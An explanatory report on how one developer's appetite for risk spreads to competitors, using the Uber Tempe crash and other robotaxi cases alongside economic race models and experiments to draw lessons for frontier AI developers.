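# How one developer's higher risk tolerance shapes safety practice across a competitive field: evidence from self-driving cars and its bearing on frontier AI

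## How can one developer's attitude to risk affect its competitors?

Companies competing to build self-driving cars or the most capable AI models differ in risk tolerance, meaning how much chance of harm they accept in exchange for speed, lower costs or market position. One company's tolerance can affect its competitors because rivals, customers and officials react to what it does. Such reactions have a longer record in the self-driving car industry, whose history includes a death, a suspended permit and several rounds of rules. That history gives some evidence about what to expect among AI developers.

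In September and October 2017, Uber's self-driving unit cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. Previously, one employee had watched the road from the driver's seat while another sat beside them and made notes on a laptop. Now the person in the driver's seat did both jobs. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the note-taking easy enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. About five months after the change, one of those cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

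At the end of 2017, before anyone had died, Uber could put up to twice as many cars on the road with the same staff as before and gather data faster. A rival could cut its own crews to keep up, or it could keep two people in each car, fall behind for a while, and wait to see whether Uber had an accident. If it did, the rival might pick up Uber's business, or it might lose its own permission to test.

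### Judging risk tolerance by conduct

Every developer professes to put safety first, so statements are little use for telling one from another. Four kinds of conduct are more informative.

The most easily observed sign of a developer's attitude to risk is the number of safety operators, whose job is to sit in a test vehicle, watch the road and take over when the system fails. Backup systems are another sign. Uber's test cars were Volvos with factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. A third sign is candour with regulators. The law review article *Regulating Robotaxis* reports that Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, described a 2023 collision to officials without mentioning that its car had then dragged the injured woman along the road.

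Speed of expansion is harder to interpret, because it has to be judged against the evidence of safety a developer already has. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in the autumn of 2026, but that Waymo was still driving seven times as many nationally. Judged by mileage alone, Waymo would look like the bolder company.

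Competitors may well imitate a deliberate trade-off that proves profitable, but they have no reason to imitate negligence, though an accident from either cause can damage the whole field. Uber banned phones in its test cars and had installed cameras facing the operators, yet supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, the NTSB found. That looks more like a failure to carry out its own policy than a deliberate trade-off. Cutting the second operator was a deliberate trade-off, with a benefit Uber could name. The Volvo braking falls somewhere between. Uber and Volvo both considered Volvo's braking system incompatible with Uber's self-driving system, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. After the crash, Uber's engineers moved their own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. Since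 the problem could be solved, testing on public roads before solving it looks like a choice.

Two competent companies may also honestly disagree about how large a risk is. In August 2026 Waymo called the plan to develop a driver-assistance product into full self-driving a "false summit", which Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read as aimed at Tesla. Data cannot yet settle many such arguments. Researchers have not agreed on how to assess the safety of these systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), and deaths are too rare to provide a reliable measure. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, the United States has about 1.33 fatal collisions per 100 million miles driven, and Waymo's cars had covered about 200 million miles by February 2026. A fleet as dangerous as the average American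 driver would average two or three fatal collisions over that distance, but would have none about 7% of the time.

Tesla's record is weaker evidence still. Its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles by December 2026, though that total may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The same average fleet would drive 10 million miles without a fatal collision nearly nine times in ten, so a clean record over that distance doesn't prove much. An honest optimist and a reckless company can therefore behave alike for years. They should behave differently after bad news, because the optimist has reason to publish it and slow down.

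### The technology, the rules and the companies

The main technical difference between driver assistance and automated driving is who has to watch the road. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a human driver remains responsible and must keep watching. An automated driving system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped district in good weather, and no human needs to watch the road. On the six-level scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, driver assistance covers Levels 0 to 2 and automated driving covers Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system reaches its limits, but at Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to do so. A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire under an automated driving system. Test cars don't fit neatly into these categories. Uber intended its software for Level 4, but while it was unfinished,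 the person in the driver's seat had to watch the road as closely as any ordinary driver.

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate their use on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards, investigates defects and seeks recalls, but it does not approve cars before they go on sale. Carmakers self-certify that their vehicles meet the standards, whereas European authorities check compliance before sale. No federal standard yet specifies how well an automated system must drive. In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to speed the development of the first such standards (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*).

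A company that adds its own driving system to an ordinary car that meets federal safety standards generally needs no federal permission. Waymo has done this (Quartz, 2026), but Zoox had to ask for an exemption because its car has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years. Before 2021, companies had no federal duty to report crashes of automated cars. The agency heard about crashes from the press, the police or companies that chose to contact it, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

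States fill the gap unevenly. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and opening a service to the public, and it can suspend any of them. Arizona requires written assurances and a plan for dealing with the police. In 2018 it required nothing extra for cars with a person inside, so Uber filed no application there. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would override state bans on automated passenger cars, though the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* described such legislation as unlikely to pass in the current session.

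Five companies supply most of the American evidence:

- Uber set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015 and sold it in 2020.
- Cruise ran robotaxis in San Francisco until California suspended its permit in October 2023; General Motors shut the company down in December 2024.
- Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the US market, with more than 400,000 trips a week by early 2026.
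- Tesla, the electric carmaker, sells a driver-assistance product called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and opened a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, at first generally with an employee in the car to watch the road.
- Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, designed its own robotaxi, in which passengers sit facing each other, and carries riders in Las Vegas.

The counterparts of self-driving car developers in AI are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies usually publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards those capabilities require. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer change its requirements in response to what rivals do. Carmakers seldom put their responses to rivals in writing.

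### What could happen to rivals, and what would show it

Rivals may take similar risks because of competitive pressure, which is the loss a careful developer expects if it keeps its precautions while a rival drops them. Formal models of safety races start from the same idea. Good evidence of this effect would be a dated change in a rival's practice, made after the first company's move, with a document or testimony that gives the move as the reason. The date alone is weak evidence, because better software reached everyone in the same years and could have led several companies to cut their crews independently. Rivals that declined the same option would count against the effect. The NTSB found that in late 2019 every company testing in Pennsylvania had two people in its cars, although the state would accept one with extra training. This is evidence against any lasting shift to single operators,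 but it doesn't show what companies were doing in late 2017, when nobody had yet been killed.

A rival may also copy a company without being under pressure, if it sees the company drop a precaution, sees no harm follow, and concludes that the precaution was unnecessary. That conclusion may be wrong, because limited exposure can hide a risk. In their fourth month, Uber's single-operator cars had allowed a larger fleet and had not yet caused any deaths. The timing of a rival's change and the reasons it cites help distinguish copying from pressure. A company that is copying waits for results and refers to them, and would make the change even if it were not falling behind, whereas a company under pressure moves before the results are in. Waymo's "false summit" remark is mild evidence against copying, but Waymo has a commercial interest in criticizing Tesla's method, and its later products will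 be better evidence than its blog posts.

An accident can also affect competitors through shared reputation, when the public, investors or officials judge every company in a field by the failure of one. Showing this requires evidence that trust, funding or permissions fell, from shortly before the accident to shortly after, for companies that had no part in it. Polls about "self-driving cars" in general cannot show whether people distinguish between the companies. Officials sometimes do, as when a California commission allowed Waymo to expand towards Silicon Valley and into Los Angeles in March 2024, just over four months after the state suspended Cruise.

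Officials can respond with a targeted action (a penalty or suspension that falls only on the company at fault) or a field-wide rule that binds every company, whoever prompted it. The best evidence that one company's conduct influenced a field-wide rule comes from members of the Pennsylvania task force that published testing guidance in July 2018. They told the NTSB that the Tempe crash and the way Uber had run its tests significantly influenced the guidance. But the state had set up the task force in June 2016, nearly two years before the crash, so some guidance was probably coming anyway. The testing permit was also voluntary, although all six companies testing in the state obtained one.

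Arizona, where the pedestrian died, suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but did not change the state's testing rules, so other companies could go on testing exactly as Uber had. California extended its regulations to cars without a person inside in April 2018, within weeks of the crash, but the crash probably did not prompt the change. The NTSB reported no such link, and agencies rarely write regulations of that kind in a few weeks.

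Finally, a careful company may gain customers, partners, permits and skilled staff from a rival that looks less safe. Growth alone would not prove this, because it can have other causes. By late 2025, Waymo had 22% of the ride-hailing market for trips within San Francisco, according to figures in *Regulating Robotaxis*, and Cruise's robotaxis had been off the city's streets for about two years. Riders may have trusted Waymo more, or they may have had one fewer robotaxi service to choose from. Surveys of why people switched would help to separate these explanations, as would growth that sped up just after a rival's accident. Unchanged growth after an accident would be evidence against the effect.

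One developer's appetite for risk may also have no effect on its competitors. The developer may harm only itself, or get lucky and harm nobody, while its rivals carry on with their plans. This outcome is easy to overlook because companies don't make the news by leaving their plans unchanged.

### What a few cases can prove

Most of the American evidence comes from two accidents, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, which are too few for any statistical method to show much. There is also no control group, because nobody can observe the industry of 2018 without the Tempe crash. Comparing states that faced the same accident helps a little, but Pennsylvania and Arizona had different attitudes to regulation before it happened.

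Uber sold its self-driving unit less than three years after the crash, which had hurt the unit's reputation. But the crash may not be why Uber sold, because Lyft, its main competitor in ride-hailing, sold its own unit a few months later without any such disaster. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, both companies sold because they didn't have the cash to continue after going public.

The most serious problem is that companies rarely publish the decisions that matter. Uber's reasons for going down to one operator became public because federal investigators asked about them after a woman died. Other companies may have considered the same cut and rejected it, or made it and had no accident, without any public record. Voluntary disclosure did little to fill this gap. When the NTSB finished its report in 2019, 62 developers held California testing permits, and 16 developers had sent NHTSA the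 safety self-assessment it had invited from the whole industry.

Stated reasons also warrant some suspicion. A company that cuts a precaution would rather attribute the change to new equipment, such as a tablet, than to saving money, and one that wants looser rules can gain by pointing to a reckless rival. Statements made before an accident, or in response to an investigator's questions, deserve more weight than a press release issued afterwards. Showing that something stayed the same is also generally easier than showing why it changed. Reading Arizona's rules is enough to see that the crash did not alter them, but connecting the crash to Pennsylvania's guidance required the testimony of that state's task force.

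## What do models and experiments predict when a rival takes more risk?

Companies rarely publish their key safety decisions, so some researchers study simplified races using models and experiments. Economists work out what a profit-seeking company would do under stated assumptions, and experimenters pay people to act as companies. When one company takes more risk, its rivals do the same in only some of these races. Whether they do depends mainly on how likely an accident is, who pays for it, and how much a company loses by coming second.

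### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, which many later researchers have built on, of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number that reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

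Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. A rival's success is therefore as good to the team as its own when *e* is 0, and as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Only the top two teams then matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, and *s* the leader's safety. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it accepts second place instead, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. It is content to lose as long as

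(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without inviting a challenge, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), or to complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25, so it wins the race but has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 0.6, that chance falls to 25%.

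Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over races in which each team's capability is random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance to 42%. The chance also falls, from 67% to 50%, if neither of two teams at maximum enmity knows any team's capability, including its own, because neither can tell that a competitor is close behind.

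The model gives every team the same enmity, so it contains no unusually reckless company. But the *e* in the condition above is the runner-up's enmity, because the runner-up is the team that must be content to lose. If that enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while the lead stays at 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, even though the leader's own attitude hasn't changed. This competitive pressure works only when the race is close, because a leader whose advantage exceeds the rival's enmity can maintain complete safety.

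Companies could reduce the pressure to take risks by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, did this in the model by having every firm promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. They also pointed out that an accident leading to a complete ban on the technology could count as a disaster in the model, even without physical destruction, because it would leave every firm with nothing.

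Real companies also differ in how many competitors they face. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates large populations of firms that either always take precautions or never do. Each firm races against the firms it is linked to and tends to copy those that earn more. When all firms have the same number of links, skipping precautions can spread even where society would be better off if firms took them. In a short race where skipping precautions makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the probability of an accident is between about 33% and 78%. Skipping precautions becomes much rarer when a few firms have many links and most have few. In short races, the well-connected firms tend to take precautions and others copy them. In long races, the well-connected firms prefer to skip precautions, but making the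 single best-connected firm always take them was usually enough to get the whole population to do the same.

The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers divided each firm's earnings by its number of links, so it seems to depend on prominent firms also being the richest. The firms differed in their connections but not in their risk tolerance, and the only firms whose behavior Cimpeanu and colleagues held fixed were safe ones. If imitation works in both directions, a prominent company that cut corners and prospered would be more dangerous than an obscure one, but these simulations are only indirect evidence for that.

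### Two firms and a prize

A simpler race shows where a firm's best choice changes. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful or both cut corners, each comes first half the time. If only one cuts corners, it comes first 80% of the time. A firm that cuts corners and comes first has an accident with probability *a*. The prize then passes to the other firm, unless that firm also cut corners and has an accident too.

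A firm that cuts corners against a careful rival can expect to win 80(1 − *a*) of the 100, and the rival gets the rest. If both cut corners, each can expect 50(1 − *a*²). The table gives one firm's expected winnings at three levels of accident risk, *a*.

| One firm's position | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.35 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cutting corners against a careful rival | 64 | 52 | 40 |
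| Careful against a corner-cutting rival | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| Both firms cutting corners | 48 | 43.9 | 37.5 |

When the accident risk is 0.2, a firm gets a higher payoff by cutting corners whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 64 instead of 50 if the rival doesn't cut corners, and 48 instead of 36 if the rival does. If one firm starts, the other follows, and both end up with 48, slightly less than the 50 each would get if neither cut corners.

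When the risk is 0.5, no firm would knowingly cut corners, but one might do so by mistake. If it believes the risk is 0.2, it expects 64 and gets 40, while its careful rival gets 60. The rival's best response is to stay careful and collect the business. But if the rival takes the other firm's corner-cutting as evidence that the precautions were unnecessary, and copies it, each gets only 37.5. Copying can therefore spread a mistake that competitive pressure alone would not.

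Between about 0.31 and 0.375, only one firm cuts corners. At 0.35, the first firm to cut corners gets 52 and the other gets 48, which is more than the 43.9 it would get by cutting corners too. In this range, the bolder firm gains a little and its rival loses, but the rival doesn't change its practices.

All three patterns occur at accident risks between 30% and 40%. Few companies could measure their own risk that precisely, so two companies with the same incentives may behave differently because they guessed differently.

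### When an accident costs everyone

The model so far assumes that an accident hurts only the firm that caused it. Suppose instead that any accident also brings a field-wide rule that costs each firm an amount *L*, whoever was at fault. A large enough *L* discourages a firm from being the first to cut corners, but it does much less to stop the other from following.

When *a* is 0.2, the chance of an accident is 16% if one firm cuts corners, because that firm must come first and then fail, and 20% if both do. A firm with a careful rival will therefore start cutting corners only if 64 − 0.16*L* is more than 50, where *L* is the cost of the rule, so a cost above 87.5 deters it. Once its rival has cut corners, a firm will probably bear the cost of the rule if the rival fails, and following the rival adds only four percentage points to the risk. It does better by cutting corners too as long as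 48 − 0.2*L* is more than 36 − 0.16*L*, which holds until *L* reaches 300, or three times the prize.

A rule that costs each firm 100 would therefore keep two careful firms careful, but if one cut corners anyway, the other would still follow. A penalty paid only by the firm that has the accident is much better at preventing this. A penalty just over 87.5 deters either firm from cutting corners first, and one just over 100 deters the other from following.

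When *a* is 0.5, the field-wide rule gives the careful firm a reason to seek limits on its rival before anything goes wrong, provided the rule costs each firm more than 25. Without the rule, the careful firm gains from its rival's misjudgment, getting 60 instead of 50. With a rule that costs each firm 40, it gets only 44. It still stays careful, because cutting corners itself would be far worse. The rival, which still believes the risk is 0.2, expects about 58 from cutting corners and continues to do so.

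Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derived a starker result for a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. In this model the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both competitors equally whoever causes it, so the harm does not affect their choice between deploying now and waiting. Tan found that a worse catastrophe does not slow the race but widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy at an expected loss. Tan argued that smaller disasters would not deter them either, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. Making the developer at fault pay does deter them, as in the two-firm example.

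*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using a model in which firms can watch each other and change speed. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits. If that danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing cannot be stable, and the leader pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. If it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The two-firm example behaves the same way when the rule costs 100.

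In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm creates danger, so a reckless company adds no risk until it takes the lead. This is a reason to pay more attention to leading developers' risk tolerance than to that of the boldest newcomer.

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly because their models rest on different assumptions about how much one competitor achieves by holding back. In Tan's model, each competitor expects the other to deploy anyway, so waiting prevents nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can pause in the hope that its rival will pause too, and can resume if the rival doesn't.

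*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for an intermediate case. Three labs race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab keeps the full advantage of arriving early but considers only its own share of the danger its speed adds. In the model, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize the labs' joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one lab slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce the assumed racing speed, so these numbers are not forecasts.

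The number and wealth of competitors also matter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms race above a critical market size even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of disaster once AGI arrives.

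### Warnings, secrets and customers

Even a precaution, such as publishing a safety warning, can make a rival speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds proof of a dangerous capability in its own AI and has to decide whether to disclose it. A warning lets other people protect themselves, for instance by patching software. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced systems, so a rival that reads the warning may conclude that it is falling behind and start its next round of research sooner. The most advanced labs have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they publish warnings less often. Because the rival knows this, it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress and in many cases speeds up only some of the time.

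Rewarding labs for issuing warnings can then make the rival accelerate more often. Over a certain range, doubling a lab's total benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one prompts the rival to accelerate, so the rival accelerates four times as often. Warnings are still worthwhile if the lab's only reward is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, because such a lab would stay silent unless it expected the warning to reduce the risk on balance. With outside rewards, a lab might issue a warning even without that expectation. In practice, this effect would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary appetite for risk, since an observer would see only that the rival had sped up.

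Economists' models lead to different conclusions about whether openness in general makes competition safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams become more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy increases the danger, because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose repeatedly and can respond to a rival's move, which gives each of them a reason to hold back. Gan found that labs would slow to the jointly best pace if they all published their research at once, since none could then get ahead.

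Carmakers and AI developers make repeated choices, so the models with repeated choices probably describe them better. But a company can respond only to what it can see. A competitor could count the people in an Uber test car but could not tell by looking that Volvo's emergency braking was off.

Customers can also discipline a careless company, at least for everyday failures. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considered several competing firms that build products on one supplier's AI model. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation. A firm that invests in safety has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors. Competition therefore leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. The model's supplier may spend too little, because it gets only part of the benefit.

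In Tsoy's model, a firm that neglects safety mainly hurts itself and helps its rivals. This follows from assuming that accidents happen often enough to affect costs predictably and that the firm deploying the product pays for them. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, for which both assumptions may fail. Deaths caused by self-driving cars are also too rare to fit the first assumption.

### What people did in an experimental race

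Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when a competitor takes risks. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act as a company racing for technological supremacy. Each round, each player chose either SAFE, which moved them forward one step, or UNSAFE, which moved them forward one and a half steps and also gave them a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

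Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which would lose them everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a player who had chosen UNSAFE in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people's willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict how they played. But participants chose UNSAFE about 56% of the time in both groups, and their gambling choices did not predict their behaviour in the race. Participants in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose UNSAFE 64% of the time. That difference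 is statistically significant, but 69% of the 10% group were South African, against 23% of the 60% group, so the risk level may not be the only reason.

The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Two players who choose SAFE throughout a nine-round race tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses UNSAFE once, that player wins outright. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player's expected reward is about 99 units. Taking a little risk was therefore very profitable in every group, but two players in the 90% group who always chose UNSAFE could expect only about 7 units each.

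After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns and found that players tended to take risks after their opponent did. Among players who had chosen SAFE in the previous round, the odds of switching to UNSAFE were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played UNSAFE. (The coefficients were 0.607 and 0.640 in two versions of the analysis, both for an average gap between the players.) This would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%. Among players who had just played UNSAFE, the odds of doing so again were about 2.7 to 2.8 times as high if the opponent had also played UNSAFE, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

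This is the most direct experimental evidence here that one competitor's risk-taking spreads to another, but it is not strong. A player who takes risks throughout may provoke the opponent into doing the same. The player's later unsafe moves would then follow the opponent's without being caused by them. When the researchers switched to a statistical model that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds ratio dropped to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

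The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen SAFE, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing UNSAFE. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without adjusting for players' first-round choices. Players who had just chosen UNSAFE were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

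Companies also differ from these players. The players pressed a button marked SAFE or UNSAFE, with their risk of a setback displayed on the screen. Uber's managers had no agreed figure for the danger when they cut the second operator, and some of the company's lapses were probably not deliberate decisions. A company also has engineers who may object and regulators who may intervene, and it stands to lose much more than £2. The experiment could not test the effects of shared reputation or field-wide rules, since a setback for one player did not harm the other.

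Formal models have similar limits. They usually treat a company as a single decision-maker that knows the probability of an accident. They can show that a motive would be strong enough to change a company's behaviour, but only records of real decisions can show that it did.

### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same race and compared their choices with those of the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56% of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 at 22% and 33%. Most models kept to a few patterns of play, while people's choices covered nearly the whole range.

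The models also differed in how they reacted to an opponent. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. It predicted almost nothing about GPT-5-nano's choices, which depended more on whether the model was ahead or behind. Claude Opus 5 chose UNSAFE almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which was closer to theory than people's choices were. The theoretical predictions come from Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation, in which profitable strategies spread through a population. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of its main version, players choose UNSAFE 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels.

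A model may make a sensible-looking choice without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but the researchers did not report the same test for them.

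The instructions had an even larger effect. In a separate set of races, Pham and colleagues described the executive in charge of each company as more or less willing to take risks. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's own attitudes to risk had made no measurable difference. The outcome of a race between companies simulated with these models would therefore depend heavily on how the experimenter described the executives.

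## What did Uber's Tempe crash change, and for whom?

The Tempe crash thoroughly changed Uber's testing but had much less effect on the rest of the industry. A few companies paused testing on public roads, but most carried on. There is no good evidence that rivals had copied Uber's weaker precautions before the crash. Uber trailed its main competitors and probably felt more pressure from them than they felt from Uber.

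### Uber's precautions before the crash

Uber moved much of its testing to Arizona after a dispute with California. In December 2016 it launched self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop the same day (Reuters, *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). The department said it could issue a permit within 72 hours of receiving a complete application (The Register, *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona*, 2016). After a week of argument, the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then trucked its cars to Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*, 2016).

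California required permit holders to report each year how often their self-driving systems disengaged, and Uber's numbers were poor. In one week of March 2017, its operators had to take over once every 0.8 miles, according to internal documents described by Morris (2017). Uber may have wanted to avoid that disclosure more than a three-day wait, although it was testing in San Francisco again by the time of the crash. One company document listed a "favorable regulatory environment" and the weather among Arizona's attractions, according to *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, a Dailymotion repost of *New York Times* text.

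*At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reported that some employees objected on safety grounds when Uber went from two people per car to one in autumn 2017. A new tablet made note-taking simpler, but the NTSB pointed out that the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use it. Uber had also removed someone who could spot a hazard the driver had missed. Google pioneered two-person crews, drawing on the practice of teams in the US military's robot-car races, according to *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 post on the Brad Ideas blog. The second person mostly watches the software but can cover for the driver for a few seconds, and having someone else in the car makes the driver less likely to drift off from boredom.

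Two automatic braking systems could have backed up the lone operator. Volvo's factory-fitted system was off, and Uber had deliberately limited the emergency braking in its own software because the software sometimes detected hazards that weren't there. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g (the car could manage about 0.92 g), the software waited one second in case the hazard disappeared or the operator took over. If the collision was by then unavoidable within the 0.71 g limit, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

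The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying braking may be reasonable in unfinished software. But the danger depends on what other safeguards are in place if the software fails, and the only one in Uber's cars was a single human operator.

Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. Supervisors usually checked videos of operators only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber therefore had evidence that some operators used their phones on the job in the same months that it began sending them out alone.

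The Information reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing group, emailed a warning to the head of the unit and six other executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that operators rarely lost their jobs over repeated infractions, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). He proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (Leftlane News, 2018).

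Uber's own records look less alarming than Miller's count. They list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may also have counted minor scrapes and damage that occurred while people were driving.

Miller had previously worked on Google's self-driving cars, which became Waymo. He wrote that after an Uber car drove along a sidewalk for several metres, colleagues "essentially ignored" the incident until he spoke up. According to Gizmodo Australia, he would not have been surprised if managers at Waymo had grounded the whole fleet for weeks over such an incident. This is only one employee's comparison, but he made it before anyone had died, when he had less reason to distance himself from Uber.

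### The crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching at about 45 mph while its operator streamed a television show on her phone. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and video recordings.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
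| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and Herzberg enters the left through lane |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and starts its one-second wait |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

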